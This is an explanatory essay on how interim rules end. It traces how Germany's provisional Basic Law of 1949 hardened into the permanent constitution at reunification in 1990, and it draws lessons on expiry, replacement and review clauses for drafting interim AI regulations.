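# Germany's provisional Basic Law and the drafting of interim AI rules

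## What makes a rule interim, and the ways it can end

West Germans adopted the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*), now the constitution of Germany, in 1949, while the Soviet Union still held the eastern part of the country. They meant it to serve only until a reunited people could write its own constitution, and they wrote in the preamble that it was for a "transitional period". Its last article provides that it will "become invalid" on the day such a constitution comes into force, in the English text published by the Quill Project. Instead, the Basic Law became the constitution for the whole nation at unification on 3 October 1990, according to GHDI, an online collection of sources on German history, and it is still in force. Governments now use similar labels for rules on artificial intelligence. China's 2023 measures on generative AI have "interim" in their title. Elsewhere, legislators pass experimental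 statutes, and companies sign pledges meant to last until binding law arrives. Whether such rules are replaced or remain in force, as the Basic Law did, depends partly on how their drafters write the provisions for ending them.

### The terms

An interim instrument is a law, treaty, regulation or pledge that its makers present as standing in for something later. For example, a ministry might issue accident-reporting rules for AI companies "until parliament passes an AI act". The instrument is interim because its makers announced it as such, whatever happens to it afterwards. The term applies to the whole text, whereas the transitional provisions in many constitutions are only part of the text. Constitute's *Transitional provisions*, a page from a database of the world's constitutions, describes these as temporary sections that guide the move from the old system to the new one. The rest of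 the constitution remains after those sections have served their purpose.

An expiry clause, which lawyers also call a sunset clause, ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone acts to renew it. It might say, for example, "These reporting rules cease to have effect on 31 December 2029." According to Capitol Weekly, the stock wording for pilot projects in California is that a section "shall remain in effect only until January 1, 2026", and the same sentence then repeals it. A milder version makes the section "inoperative" but leaves its text in the law. Even a constitution can have an expiry clause. The legal scholar Ozan Varol, interviewed by Albert (2013) in *New Scholarship Review*, defines a temporary constitution as one that lapses on its expiration date unless the country re-enacts it through its regular amendment procedure.

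A replacement clause ends a rule only when a named successor takes effect, as in "These reporting rules cease to have effect on the day the AI Act comes into force." Article 146 of the Basic Law is a replacement clause. It sets no date and does not require anyone to write the successor.

A review clause orders an evaluation by a certain date but does not end the rule. For example: "The minister shall publish an assessment of these reporting rules by 31 December 2029." The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), an official commentary on a British statute, also distinguish provisions that end legislation at a particular point from provisions that require a person to examine how well it works. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, the European Court of Auditors cites a 2017 European Parliament checklist that found review clauses in 80% of the directives and 58%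 of the regulations it covered, though the EU's lawmaking institutions had no agreed definition of one. In the auditors' sample, one law called for an evaluation after three years and another for an implementation report only after ten. The Parliament and the Council seldom respond directly to the European Commission when it sends them its reviews.

The default is what happens to the rule if nobody acts. Suppose 2030 arrives and parliament, the minister and the regulator have all done nothing. Under the expiry clause, the reporting rules have lapsed. Under the replacement clause, they are still in force because there is no AI Act. They are also still in force under the review clause, but the minister's assessment is overdue.

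Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse or continue by default, and that this matters a great deal because passing any legislation takes so much effort. One of his examples is the US Constitution's two-year limit on money for the army. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the *Federalist Papers* because it would oblige Congress to debate the army and vote on it in public at least once every two years. Gersen is less sure that this protects anyone. He notes that a law with an end date may be easier to pass and that legislators may look at it less closely at renewal, so a string of temporary acts could keep a bad policy going.

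Drafters can combine these clauses. Better Regulation's *Regulation 12 Expiry of Parts 2 and 3* (2024) reproduces a British provision under which two parts of a regulation expire at the end of 2025. The Treasury may extend them by only 12 months at a time, and each time it must report to Parliament on its progress with the legislation that will replace them.

### The four endings

When an interim rule reaches its intended end, one of four things happens. The four include renewal, even though it keeps the rule in force, because it often takes the place of an ending.

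| Ending | What happens to the rule | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | A successor takes effect and the interim rule stops | Someone writes and adopts the successor |
| Lapsed | The rule stops and nothing takes its place | Inaction, if the rule has an expiry clause; otherwise a repeal |
| Renewed | The rule continues and remains interim | A decision to prolong it |
| Hardened | The rule continues as a lasting one | A formal decision, or years of renewal and reliance |

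EY (2025) traces China's value-added tax to provisional regulations of 1994, which a full statute replaced 32 years later, on 1 January 2026 (KPMG, *China*, 2026). The American ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed despite a bill to make it permanent. Congress renewed the expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law that followed the attacks of September 2001. Gersen recounts that Congress extended them by three months in late 2005 while the argument over a longer extension continued.

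An interim rule can become permanent because an attempt to replace it fails. Zulueta-Fülscher (2015), in *Interim Constitutions*, a study for the intergovernmental institute International IDEA, notes that this happened to Hungary's interim constitution of 1989.

An interim rule can stay in force for years without anyone renewing it or declaring it permanent. It is reasonable to call its ending open after two years, but after thirty, when people have arranged their affairs around it, it has hardened. No particular day marks the change, so any count of hardened rules depends on a judgement about how long a rule must last to be included.

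Hardening also differs from entrenchment, which means the legal or practical obstacles that make a rule harder to change than an ordinary one. An interim regulation may harden and still be easy to repeal, if the ministry that made it can withdraw it with a signature. An interim constitution can be hard to change from its first day, because it claims supremacy over other law and may require a large majority for amendments. Zulueta-Fülscher advises against setting that threshold too high, since the people who draft such texts seldom represent the whole society. A hardened text can still be replaced, as Hungary's was when a two-thirds majority in parliament adopted a new constitution in 2011. The new constitution took effect in January 2012.

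### Labels and clauses

The words "provisional", "experimental" and "interim" describe what a rule's drafters intended, but they don't affect how long the rule lasts unless a clause gives them that effect.

The D.C. Circuit settled in *Career College Association v. Riley* (1996) that, under American law, the label "interim" makes a rule no less binding while it lasts. Congress had provided that new rules on student aid would apply to the 1994–95 year only if the Department of Education published them "in final form" by 1 May 1994. On 29 April the department published a set of rules titled "Interim Final Rule". An association of colleges sued, arguing that an interim rule is by definition subject to change and so cannot be final. The court called the department's choice of word "maladroit" but ruled in its favour, holding that "final" was the key word in the title and that "interim" referred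 only to the rule's "intended duration". Because the case concerned a publication deadline, it does not settle when an interim rule has to end.

Calling a rule interim doesn't shorten its life, either. The National Health Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Foreign Physicians' Temporary Practice of Medicine* (2026) set the conditions under which foreign doctors may work in China for short periods. They took effect on 1 January 1993. The Chinese authorities amended them in June 2026, and "interim" is still in the title.

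In Australia, by contrast, most regulations and similar instruments made by ministers and agencies have an end date but are not called interim. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025), they lapse automatically on the first 1 April or 1 October that falls on or after the tenth anniversary of their registration. Amending a rule does not change that date. An agency that wants to keep a rule must make it again before then. Failing that, it can ask the Attorney-General for a deferral of up to two years, or either house of Parliament can vote to keep the rule for another ten years. All of this must happen before the rule lapses, because a deferral cannot revive it. The Office warns that agencies often underestimate the work.

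An American "interim final rule" is open-ended by default, despite its name. US agencies normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before they issue a rule. When they find good cause to skip that step, or a statute lets them, they can issue a final rule at once and take comments afterwards. They typically announce that a revised version will follow, but often none does. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025 in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) and found that 64 (55%) had no later final rule. In *Interim Final Rules*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, had earlier counted 1,392 significant interim final rules since late 1993 in the White House's record of reviewed regulations. Agencies had not replaced 852 of them (61%). The Forum also cites Michael Asimow, who examined three quarterly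 samples of rules from around 1990 and found that between 42% and 53% were still in place without a final version.

These figures overstate the number of interim rules that became permanent in practice, because neither count separates rules still in use from those whose purpose has ended. GAO's set, for example, includes 30 rules for the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. That program has closed, so its rules need no final version. Both counts still show that an agency can promise a final version, never produce it, and leave the interim rule legally valid.

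### Interim instruments for AI

Experimental statutes are the most developed of the interim forms that lawmakers can apply to AI. Ranchordás and van Klink (2022), in *Editorial*, define an experimental law as a temporary one that covers a limited area or group, tests a new policy, and is expected to be evaluated at the end. They distinguish experiments by derogation, which exempt some places or people from the ordinary rules for a period, from experiments by devolution, in which a central government lets local governments try their own solutions. A statute that let hospitals in ten towns use an AI system to sort emergency patients for four years, while the usual approval rules applied everywhere else, would be a derogation. In principle, experimental statutes are the interim form best equipped to end well, because they come with an end date and an evaluation. Ranchordás and van Klink note,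 however, that legal experiments often have loose evaluation frameworks, and a legislature may then reach the end date without the evidence it was waiting for.

A temporary licence lets a named person or firm do something for a limited time, such as run driverless taxis in one city until the end of next year. The scheme that grants the licence can last much longer than the licence itself. Foreign doctors in China, for example, hold temporary licences under Interim Measures that have been in force for 33 years. A regulator might similarly issue six-month permits to AI companies for decades.

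Any American agency that regulates AI can issue an interim final rule if it can show grounds for acting quickly. It could impose a reporting duty on developers at once and hear their objections later. As described above, the duty would stay in force by default until someone removed it.

Voluntary commitments are public pledges that companies make, often while legislators are still deliberating. A company might pledge, for example, to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A pledge usually has no legal force, so the law doesn't settle whether it continues or ends if nobody acts. The company may announce that it is dropping the pledge, or it may stop keeping it without saying so. If the text sets no date and requires no reporting, outsiders may not learn that the pledge has lapsed.

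A code of practice explains in detail how to meet a more general duty. Regulators, companies or both together write such codes, sometimes to fill the gap until technical standards are ready. How binding a code is depends on the law behind it. If regulators accept adherence to the code as evidence that a company has obeyed the statute, companies have good reason to build their procedures around it. That reliance is one way interim texts become entrenched.

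### The question and the evidence

Anyone who drafts an interim AI rule has to decide which of the four endings to aim for and judge which one the wording makes likely. These can differ. The Basic Law's drafters intended it to be replaced and included a clause for that, but it hardened into a permanent constitution.

Wording may not be the main influence on whether a temporary rule is renewed. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models how legislatures decide on renewal and concludes that the outcome depends on whether certain key legislators could accept the permanent policy that would return on lapse, not on the temporary policy itself. For many AI rules, that permanent policy may be little more than general law on product safety or liability, so a drafter who adds an expiry date is also betting on how legislators will view that gap when the date comes. In *The economic effects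 of sunset laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 study he wrote with T. Jones, which found that American sunset laws worked best where the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was an active choice. Where renewal was a habit, the dates became symbolic.

There are several kinds of evidence on interim rules and how they end, and each has a weakness. A single case history, such as Germany's, can show how a provisional text came to stay and why people kept it, but not how often that happens. Comparisons with other interim constitutions and treaties cover more cases, but the countries involved are very different. Counts of statutes with expiry dates do provide rates, but mostly for taxes, agencies and other ordinary business, which changes more slowly than AI. The record of AI rules is the closest match, but it is also much the shortest.

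Interim rules that survived are also easier to remember than those that ended on schedule, because they are still there to cite. Germany's Basic Law is famous, but few people outside Lithuania have heard of that country's Provisional Basic Law, which lasted from 1990 to 1992. Lists of well-known "temporary" measures that never went away are therefore poor evidence that temporary measures generally become permanent.

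Zulueta-Fülscher counted 30 interim constitutions between 1990 and 2015. Eighteen led to a final constitution, many of them within two years, nine were still in force when she wrote, and three gave way to a second interim constitution. On those figures, replacement was the usual ending. But her list is biased toward replacement, since she left Hungary out precisely because its interim text had become permanent. She also found that arrangements negotiators make on an interim basis are more likely than not to survive into the later framework, so replacing a text does not always replace its provisions.

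## How the Basic Law came to be written as provisional, 1948 to 1949

Most interim constitutions are replaced, but West Germany's Basic Law never was. Its provisional form was a compromise. In 1948 the three Western occupying powers asked German politicians for a constitution. The politicians feared that a West German constitution would make the division of the country permanent, so they offered a text called a "Basic Law" instead, with a clause stating when it would cease to apply.

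### The Frankfurt Documents and the reply from Koblenz

After Germany surrendered in 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a zone and agreed to decide matters affecting the whole country together. That arrangement had failed by the summer of 1948. The Allied Control Council, where the four powers met, had collapsed in March, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June. The Americans and the British now wanted a West German state and overcame French resistance to it. According to Steininger, Benz and colleagues (1998), the two powers intended the new state to outdo the East in every respect, so that any move towards reunification would come from the West.

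On 1 July 1948 the three military governors handed the premiers of the western states (*Länder*) three papers, now known as the Frankfurt Documents. The English text appears in German History in Documents and Images' *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948). The first paper authorised the premiers to convene a "constituent assembly" by 1 September to draft a democratic, federal constitution with guarantees of individual rights. Each state would then hold a referendum on it, and it would bind all the states once two-thirds of them had approved. The governors asked for the form of government "best adapted to the eventual re-establishment of German unity", but they set no end date for the constitution. In the third paper they kept control of foreign relations for the time being, required their approval for any constitutional amendment, and reserved the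 right to take back full power in an emergency.

The premiers met at Koblenz from 8 to 10 July. In their reply, in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents* (1948), they accepted the task but postponed a German national assembly and a German constitution until a solution for all of Germany was possible and German sovereignty was "sufficiently restored". In the meantime, the state parliaments would elect a "Parliamentary Council" to draft "a basic law for the uniform administration" of the western zones. The premiers made no provision for a referendum and would instead ask the governors for permission to promulgate the text.

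The Americans and the British objected, but the Western powers gave way on the names. Each side got what mattered most to it. The Allies got a federal state with guaranteed rights, under their supervision and in time for the Cold War. The premiers could say that they had not founded a separate West German nation, and that the occupiers, who still held the decisive powers, could not present their arrangements as the free choice of the German people.

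### The Herrenchiemsee draft

Before the Parliamentary Council met, constitutional experts from all eleven western states spent 10 to 23 August 1948 on Herrenchiemsee, an island in a Bavarian lake, and wrote a draft. It had 149 articles, some with alternative wordings, and amounted to a complete constitution for a federal state, as Griepenburg (1986) points out. The premiers whose experts wrote it had declined to write a constitution six weeks earlier.

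Party leaders were mostly hostile to the Herrenchiemsee draft. Konrad Adenauer, the Christian Democrat who would soon preside over the Parliamentary Council, and Kurt Schumacher, the Social Democratic leader, both treated it as a non-binding exercise. It still shaped the Basic Law. Steininger and colleagues trace three lasting decisions to the Herrenchiemsee meeting: the position of the head of state, the avoidance of plebiscites, and the rule that parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor.

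The experts had not agreed on how provisional the text should be. *Synopse*, which prints the draft and the Basic Law side by side, shows two options for the draft's last article. Under the first, the Basic Law would lose its force on the day a constitution adopted by the German people in free self-determination took effect. The second was to leave the article out. The same draft also included an article stating that the basic rights could not be abolished and that motions to abolish them were inadmissible.

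### Schmid's "fragment of a state"

The Parliamentary Council, whose 65 members had been elected by the state parliaments, began work in Bonn on 1 September 1948. A week later the Social Democrat Carlo Schmid, a professor of law, gave the fullest account of why its work had to be provisional. In *Was heißt eigentlich*, a speech whose full title translates as "What does 'Basic Law' actually mean?", Schmid (1948) defined a constitution as a free people's overall decision about the form and content of its political life. He argued that people who arrange their affairs under foreign orders, and must submit the result for approval, only organise themselves and do not constitute themselves as a state in this sense. He added that an organisation need only be judged by how well it works, whereas with a constitution it matters whose will produced it.

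Schmid then argued that Germany did not need founding, because it had never ceased to exist. The surrender of 1945 was a military act, and the victors had neither annexed the country nor enslaved its people. They had blocked the German people's sovereignty and were returning it in stages, first to the municipalities, then to the states, and now to a part of the country larger than any state. What they had returned so far covered only the western zones and left out whole areas of government, such as foreign relations. The occupiers had also prescribed some of the contents of the Basic Law, would have to approve it and any amendment to it, and could revoke German self-government in an emergency.

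He concluded that people who can exercise only a fragment of their sovereignty can organise only a fragment of a state (*Staatsfragment*). He therefore rejected even the phrase "provisional constitution" if "provisional" referred only to time, because a shorter lifespan would not turn the council's product into a constitution. He said that the real constitution of the western zones was still the occupation statute, the rules by which the Allies defined their own powers.

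Schmid drew several drafting instructions from this. The Basic Law had to lapse automatically when a freely adopted constitution took effect, and it had to be possible to adopt that constitution without amending the Basic Law. The fragment had to admit any part of Germany that asked to join, with as few hurdles as possible. Its institutions should reflect the limits on its powers. He wondered, for example, whether a fragment needed a president.

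He also advised the council to make the organisation strong and complete enough to use any wider freedom the Allies granted, and even to help bring that freedom about. He wanted the basic rights to be law that anyone could enforce in court, unlike the rights in the Weimar constitution of 1919, which he called an appendage. He therefore made the clearest case for a temporary text in the same speech in which he asked for one that could serve a full state. By his own test, if the organisation worked well, there would be little to object to except its origin.

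### Approval without a popular vote

The council adopted the Basic Law on 8 May 1949, and the military governors approved it four days later. The *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949), published by German History in Documents and Images, lists several reservations. The occupation statute would override the powers of the new federation, Berlin could send only a few non-voting representatives, and most state boundaries would stay as they were until a peace treaty. The governors called the text both "this constitution" and "the provisional Federal constitution". Replying for the Germans, Adenauer thanked the governors for promising that their governments would accept only a solution for Germany that preserved freedom and law.

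The governors also wrote that they were approving the text for submission "to the German people", but no popular vote was held. The Herrenchiemsee draft had left open whether the people or the state parliaments should adopt the Basic Law, and the council chose the parliaments. Article 144 required the consent of the parliaments in two-thirds of the states. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents*, the referendum "was no longer an issue" by May 1949. This suited the premiers' original purpose, because a popular vote would have looked very much like a people giving itself a constitution, which they had set out to avoid.

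The state parliaments voted between 16 and 22 May, according to the official preface reproduced in ChanRobles' *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). Only Bavaria's rejected the text, mainly because its members thought it gave the states too little power. Greymouth Evening Star's *Western Berlin’s Approval of New Constitution* (1949) reported a vote of 101 to 64 against, after a sitting of 14 hours. Bavaria's parliament then agreed, by 97 votes to six, to accept the Basic Law as valid if two-thirds of the states approved it. The council signed and promulgated the text on 23 May.

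Thirty years after the Parliamentary Council first met, Schmid (1978) wrote in *Heute vor 30 Jahren trat der Parlamentarische Rat zusammen*, an article for his party's press service, that the Federal Republic owed its existence to the political decisions of the occupying powers and not to an autonomous German will.

### The provisional features

The drafters avoided *Verfassung*, the German word for constitution, and reserved it for the text that a reunited people would one day adopt. German History in Documents and Images' *Signing of the Basic Law (Grundgesetz) in the Pedagogical Academy in Bonn* (1949) explains that the term they chose instead, *Grundgesetz* (Basic Law), marked both the text and the state as provisional. The name had no legal consequences, since the Basic Law overrode every other German law from the day it took effect, as a constitution would.

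The 1949 preamble gave the Basic Law's purpose as providing a new order for political life "for a transitional period". It listed the states whose people had taken part, stated that they had also acted for the Germans who could not take part, and called on the entire German people to complete the unity and freedom of Germany. But the drafters also wrote that the German people had adopted the Basic Law by virtue of their constituent power, the power to make a constitution, although Schmid had told the council that the people could not yet exercise that power in full. Anyone who later wanted to treat the Basic Law as a true constitution could therefore cite the same sentence that called it transitional.

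The old Article 23 applied the Basic Law "for the time being" in the western states, which it named, and in Greater Berlin, though the governors' reservation kept Berlin from taking part fully. In other parts of Germany the Basic Law was to be "put into force on their accession", which required a declaration by the territory that wanted to join. The Federal Republic could neither declare accession on another territory's behalf nor turn down a German state that it recognised and whose people had chosen freely. The joining territory had to accept the Basic Law and the existing federal laws as they stood. The article thus met Schmid's demand for openness, but it did so by extending the interim text to more people with each accession.

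Article 146, the replacement clause, provided that the Basic Law would cease to apply once a constitution freely adopted by the German people came into force. Its wording is almost the same as that of the first option in the Herrenchiemsee draft and the clause Schmid had recommended.

The drafters set no date even for considering a replacement for the Basic Law. They named nobody to draft one, although the premiers' reply from Koblenz had mentioned a German national assembly and Schmid had spoken of one that voters would elect in full freedom. The Koblenz reply had also tied the new constitution to reunification and restored sovereignty. Article 146 included neither condition, so neither event would oblige anyone to begin the process. The article also left open whether the people would adopt the new constitution in a referendum or through elected delegates. The Basic Law would stay in force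 until a successor was adopted, and no one had a duty to start work on one.

The Herrenchiemsee draft set specific limits on several temporary provisions. It let the president delegate certain appointments only until 31 December 1950. Its articles on emergency housing measures and on denazification had an expiry clause, with the date left blank for the council to fill in. Other office-holders were to carry out the president's duties until Germany had regained adequate freedom in foreign affairs and clarified its relations with the eastern states, and a special assembly was to decide when those conditions had been met. Article 146 has no expiry date and names no body to decide when its condition has been met.

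One provisional article of the Basic Law was replaced quickly. Article 143 of the 1949 text set penalties for treason that were to apply until a federal law dealt with the matter. The federal parliament passed such a law in 1951, and the article disappeared. Parliament could write this law on its own and had an ordinary reason to do so, since treason belongs in a criminal code. Replacing the Basic Law, by contrast, depended on events in Moscow, Washington, London and Paris.

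That dependence explains why the drafters set no date. Schmid told the council that an all-German constitution required either agreement among the four occupying powers or an act of force, which he thought would be a catastrophe for the whole world. Nobody in Bonn could say when the powers would agree. If the Basic Law had expired in, say, 1959 while the country was still divided, the western states would have lost their common parliament, government and courts unless politicians had rushed through an extension. A replacement clause avoided that risk, but it also meant that no deadline would ever force politicians to consider a permanent constitution.

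### The permanent features

The council also wrote provisions that suited a text meant to last. Article 1 made the basic rights binding on the legislature, the executive and the courts "as directly enforceable law", as translated in Kommers (2000), *The Basic Law*. Parliament had been supreme under the Weimar constitution, but the Basic Law placed the constitution above parliament and created a Federal Constitutional Court to enforce it. The court can strike down federal and state laws and settles disputes between branches and levels of government.

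The council went further in Article 79(3), which Germans call the eternity clause. A two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3) forbids amendments, whatever the majority, that would affect the human dignity protected by Article 1, the principles of Article 20 (which include democracy, the rule of law and the welfare state), or the division of the country into states that share in making federal law. The clause does not protect every basic right from amendment. In 1993, parliament sharply restricted the right of asylum, which the original text had granted to all victims of political persecution.

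Kommers writes that an eternity clause in a provisional constitution "seemed jarringly incoherent". He attributes the clause to the framers' belief that the safest way to protect human dignity and the democratic, federal and social state was to put them beyond amendment, even by the people. Hitler had dismantled the Weimar democracy partly by legal means, and the framers wanted to rule out every legal way of doing so again. Schmid told the council that democracy need not create the conditions for its own removal, and that people who believe in it must find the courage to be intolerant of those who would use democracy to destroy it.

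The Basic Law was provisional, but it still needed protection for as long as it lasted, and the framers could not know whether that would be three years or thirty. Article 79(3) restricts parliament when it amends the Basic Law. But Schmid had insisted that the future constitution must be able to arise independently, without going through amendment. On that view, the German people could still replace the whole text, but no parliament could remove its protected principles in the meantime. The 1949 text doesn't settle whether a new constitution could legally abandon those principles.

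The clause also helped entrench the interim text. Opponents could change the core it protected only by replacing the whole Basic Law, which made that core harder to change than most constitutions written to be permanent.

The provisional label may also have helped the text to last. Schmid advised the council not to attempt a final settlement of economic, cultural and family life in a provisional text, and to concentrate on a clear list of individual rights. The parties disagreed sharply about the economy. Steininger and colleagues summarise Karlheinz Niclauß's view that the framers did not try to write their political goals into the text. Each side wanted wording that would keep its own reforms possible or block certain solutions. Christian Democratic and Social Democratic governments both later governed under the result.

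### How it settled, 1949 to 1989

Article 23 was first used in the west. France had separated the Saar, a coal and steel region on its border, from the rest of its occupation zone and made it a protectorate. In 1955 the Saar's voters rejected a plan to give it a European status. A treaty between France and West Germany then allowed it to declare accession, and the Saarland joined the Federal Republic on 1 January 1957. The Basic Law now covered about a million more people, with no separate vote on accession and no new constitution. The precedent was small, since joining a large democracy with a functioning government is different from merging two states. But it showed that the article worked, and from then on the only "other parts of Germany" to which it might apply lay to the east.

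West German politicians kept amending the text. The first large round of amendments, from 1954 to 1956, followed a dispute over rearmament. In 1952 Chancellor Adenauer's government decided to join a planned European army, and the Social Democrats objected that the Basic Law gave no authority to raise troops. The opposition, the government and the federal president each asked the Constitutional Court for a ruling. The 1953 election then strengthened Adenauer's coalition, which had the votes to amend the Basic Law in 1954 to allow for defence and conscription, so the court never had to rule. Twelve more articles changed in 1956. For Kommers, the most important point is that every side accepted that the Basic Law was supreme and that the court could interpret it. None of them treated its provisional status as a reason to ignore it.

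The second round of amendments, in 1968 and 1969, was larger and drew more anger. A coalition of the two biggest parties had the necessary two-thirds majority and added rules for governing during an invasion or serious unrest. The amendments of 1968 inserted sixteen new articles and repealed three. Critics feared the rules would license dictatorship, and there were violent street protests. The rules limited how long an emergency could last and barred interference with the Constitutional Court's powers during one. Further acts in 1969 dealt mainly with public finance and the division of power between the federation and the states, and they ended the Allies' remaining conditions on that subject.

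Schmid had called West Germany a fragment because it lacked both territory and powers. It regained most of its sovereignty in 1955, and by the end of the 1960s it had an army, a foreign policy, its own emergency law and control over its own federal system. This largely met one of the Koblenz reply's two conditions for a national assembly, but nobody called one because the other had not been met. West Germans had supplied the missing powers by amendment, so only the missing territory still made the Basic Law provisional.

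Kommers judged that the Constitutional Court played a larger part in this than the amendments did. It adapted the text to new conditions, and officials obeyed its rulings even in bitter disputes. From 1969 the Basic Law itself guaranteed anyone the right to complain to the court about a violation of their basic rights. In 1970 the court upheld, by five votes to three, a 1968 amendment that allowed secret surveillance of private communications without the usual recourse to the courts. In 1973 it upheld a treaty with East Germany, partly on the ground that recognising East Germany as a state would allow it to declare accession under Article 23 one day, a route to reunification that would keep the Basic Law in force.

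Kommers counts the changes up to the text's fiftieth anniversary, including the round that followed reunification in 1990:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Amending acts by 1999 | 46 |
| Articles in the original text | 146 |
| Articles by 1999 | 181 |
| New articles added | 41 |
| Articles affected, 1954–56 | 24 |
| Articles affected, 1968–69 | 61 |
| Articles affected, 1990–94 | 38 |
| Amendments to the US Constitution, 1791–1999 | 17 |

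Parliament has continued at about the same pace, and the amendment of March 2025, which loosened the limits on public borrowing, was the sixty-ninth. These figures overstate how much the Basic Law has changed. By Kommers's estimate, half of all the changes concerned details of administration, courts, taxation, emergencies and transitional matters, and nine of the seventeen articles on basic rights still had their original wording. Some of the changes also stem from the drafting, which the council did quickly and under Allied pressure. The transitional provisions alone needed about seventeen changes.

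Frequent amendment probably helped to keep the Basic Law in place. Each time West Germany outgrew the 1949 text, a two-thirds majority could amend it, which gave people who might have wanted a new constitution one less reason to ask for it. Kommers notes that West Germans reviewed the Basic Law roughly every ten years and sometimes called for a complete revision, but the reviews changed little. By 1989, he writes, most commentators thought it had stood the test of time, and it had acquired the character of a document "framed to last in perpetuity". He concedes that peace and prosperity may explain much of the stability of West German democracy, and that nobody can measure how much the Basic Law contributed.

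When the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, no court or parliament had declared the Basic Law permanent, and the wording of Article 146 had not changed since 1949. Politicians who wanted to unify quickly could cite the Saarland's accession under Article 23 as a precedent. Nobody had used Article 146, and anyone who wanted to would first have had to decide who should write the new constitution and how the people would adopt it.

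## Why the Basic Law was kept in 1990

German politicians decided twice to keep the Basic Law. In 1990 they extended it to the east instead of writing a new constitution, and in 1992 and 1993 a joint commission reviewed it and left it in place. Most of the pressures of 1990 had gone by then, so the reasons for the first decision may not explain the second.

### Two routes to one state

Accession under Article 23 needed only a declaration by the People's Chamber (*Volkskammer*), East Germany's parliament. Under international law, the Federal Republic would remain the same state and keep its treaties and its membership of NATO and the European Community.

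Article 146 set out no procedure, so the two states would first have had to agree on who should write the new constitution (most advocates wanted an elected assembly) and whether the people would vote on it. Lawyers also disagreed about what the article meant. Mangold recounts in *German Reunification* (2020) that some took it to regulate the constitutional path to reunification, while others thought it referred to the people's power to make a constitution, which the Basic Law could not limit. On the second view, an assembly could have reopened everything, including the principles that Article 79(3) bars parliament from changing.

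Chancellor Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats and their eastern allies backed accession under Article 23, as did most constitutional lawyers. About a hundred professors of constitutional law signed a public resolution defending the article. Supporters mainly argued that accession would be faster than a constituent assembly, which might have taken a year or more. Tens of thousands of East Germans were moving west every month in early 1990, and the eastern economy was failing. Unity also needed the consent of the four wartime Allies, above all the Soviet Union, and nobody knew how long Mikhail Gorbachev would stay in power or keep his offer open. Hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Supporters of accession also argued that the Basic Law had worked for forty years, while a new text would be untested.

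Civil rights groups in the east, the western Greens and many Social Democrats preferred Article 146. That spring the political monthly Blätter (1990) published a plea for a constituent assembly, signed by scholars including the jurists Erhard Denninger and Michael Stolleis. The signatories wanted public debate to test the proven parts of the Basic Law, and people in both states to have a say in the terms of unity. They also thought East Germans, who had won their political freedom at considerable risk, should not simply be handed a finished constitution.

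In their first point, the scholars assume that much of the Basic Law would survive. The two camps disagreed less about its content than about who should write it. The Article 146 route would not have given the two states equal weight unless the negotiators had agreed on equal delegations. West Germany had 64 million people and East Germany had 16 million, so an assembly elected by population would have had about four western members for every eastern one. Easterners would have helped write the constitution, and probably voted on it, but they would not have controlled the result.

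### The polls and the March election

*Constitutional Issues*, part of an online exhibition on the East German revolution, reports that in February 1990 support for accession, with the Basic Law extended to the east, was almost 90% in West Germany and about 84% in East Germany. It names neither the pollster nor the question. The wording matters because accession did not rule out replacing the Basic Law under Article 146, so someone who wanted East Germany to join could also have wanted a later vote on the constitution. The figures are good evidence that people wanted unity on western lines, but much weaker evidence that they wanted no new constitution.

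The People's Chamber election of 18 March 1990 was the only free one in East Germany's history. Alliance 90 (*Bündnis 90*), an electoral list of civil rights groups, campaigned for a new constitution. Its poster, which is reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, read "Art. 23. Kein Anschluss unter dieser Nummer". The second sentence is the German telephone message for a number not in service, but *Anschluss* is also the word for Hitler's annexation of Austria in 1938. Alliance 90 won about 3% of the vote. The conservative Alliance for Germany and the liberals, who both supported accession, won 48% and about 5%. The Social Democrats, who had leaned towards Article 146, came second with 22%.

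A dossier by the Bundestag, the directly elected house of the federal parliament, puts turnout at 93.4% and treats the result as a mandate for rapid unification, which seems fair. Whether it was also a mandate for the Basic Law as it stood is disputed. Berlit (1994), in *(K)eine neue Verfassung für das geeinte Deutschland?* ("A new constitution for united Germany, or none?"), attributes the view that it was to the constitutional lawyers Josef Isensee and Paul Kirchhof and rejects it. He argues that people who had just brought down one political order were unlikely to have given up a say in shaping the next. The parties that backed accession took about 53% of the vote, well below the 84% in the February poll. Part of the gap must come from voters who wanted unity but chose a party with other ideas about how to reach it.

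### The Round Table draft and the accession vote

East Germany drafted a new constitution but never adopted it. From December 1989, opposition groups and the old ruling parties met at a Central Round Table to steer the country towards the election, and a working group there began the draft. The group planned a referendum on the text after the election. By the time the draft was ready in April, the election had produced a majority that did not want it. Alliance 90 and the Greens brought it to the People's Chamber, which voted 179 to 167 against sending it to committee.

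According to *Constitutional Issues*, opponents feared that the draft would prevent rapid unification and thought its social welfare provisions were unaffordable. Critics also objected that it was written for a state expected to last for some time, a second and better Federal Republic. The draft covered only East Germany, so the vote was not a direct refusal of Article 146, but it removed the only finished text that easterners could have taken into a joint assembly. In June the chamber instead adopted a set of basic principles with constitutional rank, including a commitment to the social market economy. These allowed East Germany to transfer sovereign powers to West German institutions, and the West German mark became its currency on 1 July.

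After that the eastern parties argued mainly about the date. In the minutes of the Volkskammer (1990), one speaker called the old East German constitution superfluous and even harmful and wanted the Basic Law introduced as fast as possible. The applause came mostly from the German Social Union, a small conservative party. Another speaker in the minutes, applauded by the Social Democrats, Alliance 90 and the former communists, accepted Article 23 "if there is no other way now" but wanted accession to wait until an all-German parliament had convened, so that East Germany would have a working government and parliament in the meantime.

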